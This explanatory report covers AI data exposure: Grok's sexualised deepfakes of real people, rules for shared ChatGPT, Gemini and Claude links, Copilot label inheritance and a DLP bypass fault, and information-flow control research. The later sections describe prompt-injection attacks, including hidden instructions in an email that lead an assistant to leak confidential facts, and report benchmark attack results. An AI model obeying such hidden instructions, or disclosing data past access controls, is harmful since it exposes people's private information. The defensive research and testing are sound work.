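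The limits had gaps even within X. Kotaku reported that people without a subscription could still reach the image tool through an "Edit image" button. After the later announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The article also reported that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website.

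Material on the website was also much more explicit. According to Kotaku, a January investigation by WIRED found graphic and sometimes violent sexual imagery there, including videos of recognisable celebrities. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to French regulators. The sample does not give a rate for all Grok users, since most of what people make there stays private.

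*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found in January that people could make sexualised images on the website without a login, bank card or identity check. Where the site asked about age, users only had to tick a box. CIR tested making images rather than opening shared links, but a site that has not established its image makers' ages has no reliable adult-only decision to pass on to viewers.

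The law may explain part of the mismatch. AI Forensics noted that the European Union's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own website and apps. CIR described a similar gap in the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Regulators therefore mainly pressured X, where the pictures were most visible.

In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised, nonconsensual images and videos of celebrities and a politician, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The site hid creation times, so WIRED could not tell how many were made after xAI tightened its filters. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced the undressing of real people.

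xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had made technical changes to stop users altering clothing in photographs, and had added checks across social media to find offending content. The Commissioner concluded that the company had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions about the June material, but the images and videos soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X took down posts linking to them. The companies could evidently remove content once a journalist had found it. A filter that rechecked each image when someone created a public link would have had a chance to find it first.

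### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude check now

The three services' documentation describes these rules for reading a shared conversation:

| Type of link | Who can read it | Does the reader's age matter? | When does access end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Anyone with the address | No check documented | When the maker deletes the link |
| ChatGPT, managed workspace | Eligible members of that workspace | No check documented | When the maker deletes the link |
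| Gemini, public link | Anyone with the address | Only for continuing the chat | After six months by default, or on deletion |
| Claude, public link | Anyone with the address | No, because no account is needed | When the maker turns it off |
| Claude, invitation | The invited email address, after sign-in | No check documented | When the maker removes the person |

Gemini comes closest to having an age rule. In an announcement about sharing for organisations, Google (2026) said that anyone with a public link can read the chat, but users under 18 cannot continue it. A 15-year-old is therefore protected from what Gemini might write next, but can still read everything it wrote for the adult who shared the chat.

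The protections in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* depend on the teenager's account, but opening a personal link doesn't require an account. If a teenager with an account continues an adult's conversation, ChatGPT makes a private copy in the teenager's account. New replies there should presumably follow the teenager's rules, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe filtering the earlier messages.

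Workplace rules are much stronger, since nobody outside a ChatGPT workspace can open its links. A workspace's settings can also limit its members' access to links from personal accounts, although an employee could presumably open the same link while signed out. Information can still reach the wrong coworkers, because a workspace link may include messages added after sharing, whereas a personal link shows a fixed snapshot. Someone who adds a salary to an old conversation may forget who already has the link.

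Google turns public Gemini links off by default for organisations. If an administrator allows them and later turns them off again, existing links keep working until someone deletes them, according to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*. Google has also announced sharing through Drive, its file storage service, which Android Authority described as giving Gemini chats the same access controls as other Drive files.

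Anthropic now makes invitations the default way to share a Claude chat. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, the recipient has to sign in with the invited email address, and a forwarded invitation will not open for anyone else. Team and Enterprise members cannot create public links. If their administrator turns off external sharing, outsiders lose the access they already had.

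A snapshot can still reveal information from sources that the recipient can't open. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* explains that Claude leaves out attached files and raw tool output but includes its own replies. If Claude has quoted a salary from an attached spreadsheet, the recipient can see the salary but not the spreadsheet. Anthropic also warns that figures from linked bank accounts will be visible if they appear in Claude's replies or charts.

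### What each remedy would have stopped

The remedies for shared links address different failures:

| Remedy | Search engines listing chats | A 15-year-old opening an adult's link | Sexualised images of real people on Grok links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with an invited address | Stops it | Stops it, unless the maker invites the teenager | Keeps out strangers, but not invited viewers |
| Applying the rule to each viewer | Stops it only for chats marked as restricted | Stops it if the recorded age is right | Stops it only if the service also rechecks the image |
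| Expiry | Shortens the exposure | Stops late openings | Shortens the exposure |
| Revocation | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices |
| Noindex instruction | Mostly stops it | No effect | Little effect on links posted on X |
| Age-restricted flag on a post | Little effect | Works only where the platform enforces the flag | Hides the post from minors only |

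An invitation is the best protection for workplace information, because the maker usually knows which colleagues should have it and the employer controls their accounts. Invitations are much less effective at enforcing age limits, because an email address does not show its owner's age and the maker may not know or care about the service's age rule.

Applying the rule to each viewer works better for age restrictions. The service could rate a conversation once, when the maker creates the link, and store the rating with the snapshot. Each time someone opens the link, the service would compare the rating with the viewer's account. It would show signed-out visitors, including preview bots and crawlers, only what it would show a teenager. This requires little computation, but adults would have to sign in to read some pages, which would give the service a record of who read them. The service would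 also need to rate old links again whenever it changed its rules.

An age-restricted flag is weaker because it applies to the post rather than to the page it links to. If someone copies the page's address into a group chat, the flag is not copied with it.

None of these measures can stop a permitted viewer from saving a copy. According to TechSpot, people had saved and circulated many of the Claude chats before the links left the search results. Archive services may also keep copies that Anthropic's noindex instruction does not govern, according to the company's help page. No service can control screenshots, but some of the copies are on the services' own computers. When a recipient continues a shared ChatGPT or Gemini conversation, the service stores a new version in that person's account, and deleting the original link does not remove it. OpenAI and Google could apply a later restriction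 to those copies if they recorded which link each one came from. Shared Claude chats are view-only, which avoids creating such copies.

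## Do document permissions and labels survive an AI summary?

When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, creates one document from another, it usually copies the original's label onto the new file. A summary that appears as a chat message keeps much less protection. In a shared channel, Microsoft's agent checks whether the person asking may read the source, then lets that person decide whether everyone else should see the answer.

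### One person asking

Copilot has the same permissions as the person using it. If Tom, an analyst, can't open the salary schedule, Copilot can't use it to answer him, whether or not the file has a label.

A sensitivity label, such as Confidential, is a classification stored in a file's metadata. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that each item can have only one label and that administrators rank labels by priority, normally with the most restrictive highest. Some labels only mark a file, while others encrypt it and grant usage rights, which determine what each authorised person can do with the contents.

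Two of these rights matter for summaries. VIEW lets someone read an encrypted file, and EXTRACT lets them copy text from it. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, Copilot will summarise the file only for a user who has both. If Tom has only VIEW, Copilot can give him a link to the file but no summary, and he can't use Copilot while he has the file open. Recipients of an email marked "Do Not Forward" don't get EXTRACT, but recipients of one marked "Encrypt-Only" do. Whoever encrypts an item always keeps EXTRACT.

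When Copilot writes a new document, the label also has to reach the new file. Microsoft's training material gives the example of a proposal based on two sources, a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential:

1. Copilot checks that the user may open both files and, if they are encrypted, that the user has EXTRACT on both.
2. It compares the two labels and selects Highly Confidential, which has the higher priority.
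3. It writes the proposal and applies that label to it.
4. If the label encrypts, only the people it authorises can open the proposal.

If the user had already labelled the draft Confidential by hand, Copilot would change the label to Highly Confidential, but it would keep any label ranked above that. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the administrator hasn't made it available to this user, it doesn't add the text. Inheritance works this way in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.

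Taking the highest-priority label works well if everyone who may read Highly Confidential files may also read Confidential ones. It can fail when the labels belong to different teams. Suppose the salary schedule has a Highly Confidential label that gives access to Maya, the finance chief, and Priya, the head of personnel. The budget has a Confidential label that gives access to Maya and Tom. Maya asks Copilot for a report that draws on both files. The report inherits the salary schedule's label, so Priya can open it and read figures from the budget, which she can't open. Only Maya may read both sources, but that can't be determined from the labels' priority order alone.

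An organisation could create a label for every combination of teams, but nine teams have 511 possible combinations, and Microsoft supports at most 500 labels that encrypt for specified users. It also recommends far fewer, because people apply labels less effectively when they have too many to choose from.

### Where Copilot loses the label

Microsoft's guidance documents several cases in which the label or the EXTRACT check fails to reach Copilot's answer:

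| Source | What happens |
|---|---|
| A file or message inside a labelled team or site | The label on the team or site does not pass to the items in it, so Copilot has no label to show or copy |
| A labelled Teams chat or meeting | Copilot does not recognise the label, and new documents cannot inherit it |
| A labelled meeting invitation | The label covers the agenda, but not the date, time or recipients |
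| Outside data reached through a plugin or connector | Copilot Chat ignores any labels and encryption from the outside source |
| A file that someone encrypted separately from its label | Copilot Chat can return the text to a user who has VIEW without EXTRACT |
| An encrypted page open in the Edge browser | Copilot can use the text without EXTRACT, unless the organisation has set up data loss prevention in Edge |
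| A file whose author chose the permissions individually | New documents cannot inherit the label, so Copilot does not let the user add the text to them |

Only the last case errs on the side of caution. In the others, someone can receive text without the label or usage restriction its owner expected.

A "Confidential" label on a team controls who can enter the team and how its members share things outside it, but a summary of the team's messages in Copilot Chat won't display the label. This gap for teams and sites is probably the easiest to misunderstand, because somebody who labels a team could reasonably assume that its conversations are confidential too. A default label on the site's document library would help with files, but not with messages.

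Outside data is a smaller problem in most organisations because few outside sources support Microsoft's labels. Power BI, Microsoft's tool for charts and reports, is one that does.

Microsoft (2026) announced in December that sensitivity labels now carry over to Teams meeting recordings and to notes in Loop, its tool for shared documents. An administrator has to turn this on, according to Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts*.

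### The Copilot fault of early 2026

An organisation can also stop Copilot from processing labelled content, even for people who are allowed to read it. This requires a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules that detect sensitive items and block certain uses of them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows such a rule working. The site's tester sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

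On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite a policy against it. In an advisory on 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders did not appear to be affected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

According to TechInformed, public copies of the incident record do not show how many organisations or emails the fault affected, or when Microsoft introduced it. Copilot may therefore have been processing these emails well before anyone complained.

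Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). This is plausible, because in a fuller version of the statement, quoted by WFMD, Microsoft specified that the user had written the emails. An employee who asked Copilot about a legal dispute might have received a summary of their own emails, but not of a colleague's.

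Microsoft's reply covers only one of the two restrictions on the emails, though. File and mailbox permissions control which people may read an email, and nothing suggests that these failed. The DLP policy controls whether Copilot may process it. That policy failed because Copilot Chat didn't apply it to those two folders, even though the email was labeled and the rule was in place. A company that had set the policy to keep Copilot from processing its confidential email had good reason to complain, even if no employee read anything new.

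Ordinary encryption would not have reliably prevented this either. The person who encrypts an email always has the EXTRACT usage right, so Copilot's rights check allows it to summarise mail that its user wrote and encrypted. Most encrypted mail in Sent Items and Drafts is of this kind. Double Key Encryption, a stricter form, should have stopped it because Copilot can't access the contents at all.

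Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release. Administrators can repeat the Project Bunny test in each folder themselves.

### When the whole channel reads the answer

So far the person asking has also been the only reader. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, describes a case with more readers. A finance chief has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the finance chief's permissions, which include access to salaries. Some members of the channel don't have that access, but everyone in the channel can read what the agent posts.

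This mistake is easy to make because agents usually get access through OAuth, the standard for letting a program use a person's accounts. OAuth was designed for a program that acts for one person with some of that person's permissions. The OpenID paper notes that an agent has no standard way to work out which permissions all the members of a channel share.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) extends the example. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, and the agent retrieves the executive salary schedule along with the budget. It then tells the whole channel what the chief executive earns, even though no one has attacked the system and the analyst's question was reasonable.

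A simple rule would prevent this: the agent may retrieve a file only if every person who will read the answer may open that file. In symbols, if V is the set of people in the channel and R(f) is the reader set of file f, the agent may use f only when V ⊆ R(f). Maya, Tom and Priya can show how it works:

| File | Maya | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary schedule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Budget | Yes | Yes | No |
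| Holiday calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three are in a channel, and Tom asks about the compensation budget. The files that the agent can use depend on whose permissions it checks:

| Permissions checked | Files the agent can use | Who learns something they shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's, because she set up the agent | All three | Tom (salaries) and Priya (budget) |
| Tom's, because he asked | Budget and holiday calendar | Priya (budget) |
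| Everyone's | Holiday calendar | Nobody |

Checking the person who asked is better than letting the agent use Maya's access for everyone. But if Maya asks, the agent can use all three files again. If Tom leaves the channel, the last rule allows the salary schedule and the holiday calendar, because Maya and Priya may both open them.

The same problem can arise without a channel. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes Alice using an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant searches files that Alice is allowed to read, even though the reply will go to Bob. If Bob hides instructions in his email, the assistant may encode confidential facts in the draft without Alice noticing. The researchers report that such attacks can succeed even when a person reviews both the email and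 the draft. They propose that the assistant use only content that everyone in the exchange is authorised to see.

The system has to check permissions before the model reads the files, because a filter on the finished answer can't reliably trace a sentence to its source. Kolhe prefers to give the agent credentials that can't open the salary schedule. The argument is sound, although Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access-control products.

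### Has anyone tested the rule?

In *Authorization Before Context* (2026), Sibo Liu, an independent researcher, tested the rule on an agent's memory. Each remembered fact carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the fact only if everyone now in the conversation is on that list. If it can't establish who is present, it uses only public facts.

In a larger test in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Two implementations of the rule assembled 200,000 contexts (the material given to a model before it answers), and none contained a forbidden fact. A search that ignored the audience put forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts. The rule keeps out all forbidden facts when applied correctly, so the test mainly shows that the software applied it correctly.

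The more interesting finding is that the rule made permitted facts easier to find. Liu measured how much of the relevant, permitted evidence appeared among the first five search results:

| Search method | Share of permitted evidence found |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the audience | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 74.0% |
| Searching everything, then removing forbidden facts | 97.2% |
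| Checking the audience before ranking the results | 97.2% |

Ignoring the audience does badly because similar facts about other people fill the five places. Separate memories do badly because the agent can't use something Bob heard in a group when it later talks to Bob alone. The last two methods tied, so in this test it made no difference whether the check came before or after the search, as long as it came before the facts reached the model. The tie might not hold in a larger collection, because the third method examined only the top 20 results and would have nothing left if all 20 were forbidden.

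### What Channel Agent checks

Channel Agent, Microsoft's agent for shared channels in Teams, answers questions from a channel's messages, files and meetings. Microsoft's *How to get answers to questions using Channel Agent* describes it as in public preview. Microsoft's guidance for administrators says the agent respects the EXTRACT right of the person asking but does not check the permissions of everyone in the channel. It could therefore summarise a file for members who can't open it. Microsoft says the agent warns the person asking and administrators can turn it off.

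According to Microsoft's setup page for Channel Agent, the warning appears when the person asking can access a file that other members cannot. The agent asks whether to share the response with the group, and the person can review it first. The agent also asks this when it cannot check everyone's access. Topedia's *SharePoint Agents in Teams Channels* (2025) describes a similar prompt from another kind of agent in Teams.

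A warning is much better than silent disclosure, and Maya may well be entitled to tell the channel about salaries. But the prompt lets anyone who can read and copy from the file do the same, including people its owner never authorised to share it. People also get used to prompts, and the OpenID paper warns that users who receive too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex.

The other documented limits mostly concern what happens to an answer once the agent has posted it:

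- The answer displays the highest-priority label among its sources but does not inherit that label's controls. Members can copy the text, and another channel's agent can use it.
- Information barriers, which companies use to keep certain groups of staff apart, do not apply. The agent may return information that crosses them.
- The agent adds a meeting summary to its knowledge if nobody rejects it within 24 hours. It can then use the summary to answer any member of the channel, including people who missed the meeting and can't open its transcript.
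- If someone adds the agent to a group chat or meeting, people from outside the channel can't question it, but they can see its answers to others.

New files get better protection than chat answers. Microsoft's page on data security for Channel Agent gives the example of a Loop component (a small shared document) based on a file whose encrypted label limits access to people on "Project Bluebird". The component inherits the label, so nobody outside the project can open it. But if a project member asks for the same information in chat and agrees to share the answer, the whole channel can read it.

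Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a DLP policy can keep Channel Agent from summarising a file. The guidance for administrators says they can't stop the agent from summarising files that a DLP policy identifies, but the setup page says the agent won't use files with policies that prevent AI use. The data-security page supports the administrator guidance, because the only DLP capability it lists for Channel Agent is scanning messages for sensitive data. An administrator who depends on such a policy should test it with a harmless file before adding the agent to a channel.

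Channel Agent is much stricter with people outside the organisation. Office365ITPros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) found that it refused to answer in channels with guests. The review calls this "just silly", because companies that pay for Copilot often work with guests. The restriction is blunt, but it takes every reader into account. Members without a Copilot licence can't question the agent, but they can still read everything it posts.

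### What the rule costs

Limiting the agent to files that everyone in a channel can open can leave it with very little to say. In the channel with Maya, Tom and Priya, it can answer only questions about holidays. Larger channels are more restrictive. If each member independently had a 95% chance of being able to open a given file, then in a channel of ten the agent could use about 60% of the files, and in a channel of 50 about 8%. Real permissions tend to follow departments, so the agent would be able to use more files than this in a finance channel and might be able to use fewer in a company-wide one. Adding a single contractor with no access to internal files would limit it to public information.

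Liu's figure of 97.2% does not measure this loss, because it counts only evidence that everyone present was allowed to see.

Companies face the same trade-off when they train a model on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues would give a model only to people who may read every document used to train it. In the example, only Maya could use a model trained on all three files, but everybody could use one trained on just the holiday calendar. Their method looks for a large group of people who all have access to a large set of documents. Microsoft offers a version of it in Copilot Tuning.

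A private reply would avoid some of the thin answers. Microsoft has a developer preview of targeted messages, which let an agent reply in a shared channel so that only one person sees the answer. Maya could ask about salaries in the channel and get a full reply that only she can see, while the agent posts whatever it can for the others. The agent would need to check only Maya's permissions for her reply. She could still choose to paste it into the channel.

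The agent also has to explain why an answer is incomplete without revealing too much. When Copilot refused to disclose the Project Bunny email, it confirmed that the email existed. That did no harm in a private chat with the person who wrote the email, but in a shared channel it could reveal a planned merger. In Liu's system, a direct search for a person or project returns the same "not found" response whether the information is forbidden or doesn't exist. This hides whether restricted information exists, but Maya may conclude that the agent is broken when it can't find her own salary file.

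People who join a channel later cause a different problem. The agent checks who is present when it answers, but the answer stays in the channel. Suppose Maya and Priya discuss salaries with the agent on Monday and add Tom on Friday. If Tom can scroll back, he can read the salaries, even though the agent followed the rule on both days. To prevent this, as with shared links, the service would have to store a reader set with each answer and check every new member against it.

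Liu's version of the rule can also be too strict with newcomers. Tom was not present for anything said before Friday, so the agent can't use Monday's harmless discussion of the office move while he is in the channel, even though he can scroll up and read it. Somebody could authorise the agent to use that discussion with Tom present, but Liu's design requires a separate decision for each item.

The rule also depends on the permissions being correct. If an employee has mistakenly shared the salary schedule with the whole company, every member of the channel passes the check and the agent may post the salaries. Liu acknowledges that the software will also carry out the wrong decision if the system matches an account to the wrong person.

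Microsoft sells a stopgap for badly shared files, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Office365ITPros recommends it to every organisation that uses Copilot. While someone corrects the permissions, it would protect the salary schedule, but Maya could not search the schedule with Copilot.

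## Can an agent keep track of who may see what it has read?

An agent can keep track of who may see what it has read, provided that ordinary software around the model does the tracking. The software attaches a list of permitted readers to everything the agent reads, combines the lists as the agent works, and checks the combined list against the recipients before the agent sends anything. This method, called information-flow control, can stop an agent from emailing a salary to the wrong colleague, but it also blocks many harmless messages. Much of the recent research is on safe ways to let those messages through.

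### Reader sets

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the method to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model, which gives every value a security class, or label, and lets the value flow only where the ordering of the labels permits. A lattice is a set of labels, some stricter than others, with a way to combine any two into the most lenient label that is at least as strict as both. The simplest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret, and anything derived from both kinds of data is secret.

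*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a lattice whose labels are sets of permitted readers. A smaller set is a stricter label, and combining two labels keeps only the readers who appear in both.

Suppose Ana and Ben may read file A, while Ana and Chloe may read file B. The label for anything derived from both files is:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Chloe} = {Ana}

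So the agent may show a comparison of the two files only to Ana. Information-flow control uses the same test that the shared-channel rule applies before an agent opens a file, V ⊆ R, which requires every recipient in V to be in the reader set R. But it lets the agent open the file and applies the test when the agent sends something.

Intersection would also have kept Priya from reading the budget figures in Maya's report, which inherited only the higher-ranked label.

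Most agent systems add a second label, for integrity, which records whether data came from a trusted source. It protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page for the agent to obey. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the software can block consequential actions such as paying an invoice. Integrity labels do not record who may read the result, but most of the test results below concern them.

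### Why one file can restrict everything after it

Suppose the agent has read both files and then writes a sentence that uses only file A. Ben may read everything in file A, so he could safely receive the sentence. But the agent's label is now {Ana}, so the software blocks the message.

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace a value from one variable to the next and show that file B never affected it. A language model mixes its inputs, so the software has to treat every word of the output as affected by file B. File B might, for instance, have changed which facts the model chose from file A.

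The label only gets stricter as the agent reads more files. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep, and models a system in which nothing can loosen a label. If each colleague of the user had a 90% chance of being allowed to read any given file, independently of the other files, the agent could write to about 35% of them after reading ten files and about 4% after reading 30. Real permissions overlap more than this, because people in one department tend to have access to the same files. However, once the agent has read a single file that only Ana may read, it cannot write to anyone else.

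Researchers have tried to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer using only those inputs. The second answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model did not have the other inputs when writing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests further research on measuring how much removing or altering an input changes the output, and on examining the model's internal workings.

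### Keeping the contents away from the planner

The most developed remedy is to ensure that no single model reads everything. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues turned it into a working agent called CaMeL, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft did the same with FIDES. In both, a planning model decides what to do, and an isolated model reads documents but has no tools.

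Suppose Ana asks the agent to email Ben a summary of file A, and then to tell her how file B changes the picture. If FIDES hides data according to its reader set, the task goes as follows:

1. The planner asks to open file A. The file tool returns the text with the label {Ana, Ben}.
2. Ordinary code compares this label with the planner's own label. The file's label is stricter, so the code seals the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
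3. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise the variable. The code puts the summary in a second variable, which inherits the label {Ana, Ben}.
4. The planner asks the email tool to send the second variable to Ben.
5. The code confirms that Ben is in the label, inserts the summary into the email and sends it.
6. The planner opens file B in the same way and asks the isolated model to compare the two files. The comparison gets the label {Ana}, so Ana can see it and Ben can't.

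This solves the problem of the harmless sentence, because the model that wrote Ben's summary would have received only file A even if the agent had opened file B first.

The planner's next step sometimes depends on what a document contains. If Ana asks the agent to schedule any meetings that her emails request, the planner has to find out whether there are any. In FIDES, the planner can open a variable and read it, but the planner's own label then becomes as strict as the variable's. It can also have the isolated model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and open only that answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL does not let the plan depend on what the tools return.

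CaMeL's planner writes its plan as code before it sees any outside data. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for checking those records. According to Girrens and Wang, these policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but the guarantee depends on every tool's policy being correct.

### Who may loosen a label?

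A system that only tightens labels would eventually be useless, so it also needs declassification, which loosens them. Allowing Ben to see a figure from file B is an example. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Letting the agent follow instructions in an outside supplier's email would be endorsement.

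FIDES can base declassification on how much information an answer can hold. It records whether a value is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a fixed list or free text, so a policy can release yes-or-no answers while blocking free text. This works well against hidden instructions, because it is hard to fit a malicious command into a single "yes", but it protects secrets less well. One yes-or-no answer can reveal whether Ben is going to lose his job, and 17 are enough to identify any whole-dollar salary below $131,072. A policy that releases short answers should therefore also limit which questions the agent may ask, or at least how many.

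Several of these systems also allow a much broader exception, called robust declassification. The rule that Kolluri and colleagues use lets the agent send data if every recipient is in the reader set or if the decision to send came from a trusted context, because a user probably intended the disclosure if no outsider's text influenced the planner. This is sensible protection against prompt injection, but it does not enforce an audience-dependent restriction. If Ana carelessly asks the agent to send file B to Ben, the rule allows it, even though Ben isn't permitted to read file B. The rule would also allow the agent to send data to the wrong person if the planner chose the recipient by mistake. An organisation that wants the reader set to be binding has to remove this exception and require V ⊆ R for every message.

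A person can then authorise individual disclosures. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a whole document as trustworthy but not declassify a whole document, because whether a private fact may be released depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the agent asks the user about each message.

However, the user may not be the right person to ask. Ana can read file B, but its owner may never have authorised her to share it. Under originator control, that decision would belong to the owner. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to enforce this. An administrator registers authorities, which can be people, fixed rules or another model, and specifies in advance which releases each may approve. An approval covers one exact message to exact recipients and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent can't reuse it for the next message. The system can also require several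 approvals, for example from the owners of both files.

Kravchenko and colleagues treat redaction separately. An administrator can register a program that removes details such as names and account numbers, and specify the label its output may have. Nobody then has to approve each redacted report, but everyone depends on the program to find all the names.

### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 attacker goals, which the test hides in material that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 hidden instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out none once the researchers added the checks, so the sealed variables were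 not what stopped the last attacks. Their main benefit was to let the agent complete more work under the same checks:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because its policies allowed many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the variables made the tasks harder without much benefit. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

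In these experiments, FIDES sealed data only when its integrity label was stricter than the planner's, never because of its confidentiality label. The design permits the sealed summary for Ben, but the benchmark therefore did not measure how well an agent would handle many overlapping reader sets.

Kolluri and colleagues built their agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. They told the planner which labels and policies applied, and required it to give a justification before opening a variable. An agent that knows a document will restrict its later actions can postpone reading it or avoid reading it. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. With o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

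Asking users for approval less often probably also improves their decisions. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

APPA focuses on what an agent can do after the software blocks an action. It gives the agent a list of permitted options, such as getting an approval, running a redaction program or completing a missing step. An agent can also read a restricted document in a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that it later discards. The branch takes on the document's stricter label, while the main conversation keeps its own. The branch can return an answer without restricting the main conversation only if the answer fits a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the administrator has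 decided that such answers may carry a more lenient label.

APPA also checks a tool's declared effects before running it. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A system that checked only the agent's current label would allow this, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label to the agent's before checking whether the tool may run.

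Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA on 24 security tasks and 20 office scenarios, five times each, with three models and two sets of instructions. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and instructions, and they observed no successful attack in 1,320 episodes. The attacks did succeed against comparable agents with permissive settings, in 30% to 69% of cases. If the episodes were independent, the result would put the true rate of successful attacks below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But they were not independent, because the tests repeated the same 44 tasks, and an attacker who studied APPA might find an attack that those tasks did not include.

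On the office scenarios, one model completed 88% of runs with the full system, 56.5% without the temporary branches and 35% without the list of permitted steps. Attacks failed against all three versions. The office scenarios also tested whether information went only to the allowed recipients, which makes them more relevant to audience-dependent restrictions than AgentDojo. APPA did much better on these scenarios than two versions of FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the policies they wrote for FIDES did not include the recipient rules.

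### Labels that last until the next day

An agent that doesn't keep its labels could read file B on Monday and tell Ben about it on Tuesday. Girrens and Wang's SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label whenever the agent uses the result again. The planner sees only a description of the stored result, such as "total from the Acme invoice", and must write a complete plan before any tool runs. Ordinary code then checks every step of the plan. If an item in the final answer is not allowed, the code replaces it with a redaction mark and shows the rest.

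SPA allowed none of the attacks on the original AgentDojo tasks and 0.2% of those on a version that spreads each task over several requests. But label checking reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original version and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer one. It also added little measured security. Without the labels, attacks succeeded only 0.4% and 0.3% of the time, respectively, because the planner never saw the hostile text. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks are a weak test of memory, since few were designed to wait for a later request.

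Integrity checks rejected most of the plans, so the lost work should not count against reader sets. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information, such as the amount on a supplier's invoice, and SPA has no way to endorse that information.

Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, applies labels to an agent that types commands into a computer's shell. A short command can start a program that opens hundreds of files, so nobody can reliably predict its effects from the text. Flowsh monitors which files and websites the command uses and combines their labels. It checks changes to files before applying them and network requests before sending them, since nobody can recall a request after a server has received it. It stores the labels with the files on the disk, so they remain for the agent's next session, but an email attachment would not normally carry them.

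Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive setup that had to ask for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on 89 programming tasks. It completed 88.2% of the office runs and 67.8% of the programming runs, compared with 96.1% and 77.5% for the permissive setup. When nobody was available to give approval, Flowsh's completion rates fell to 58.8% and 61.8%, but all 40 attacks failed, even though the test let the attacker dictate everything the model did after reading the hostile text.

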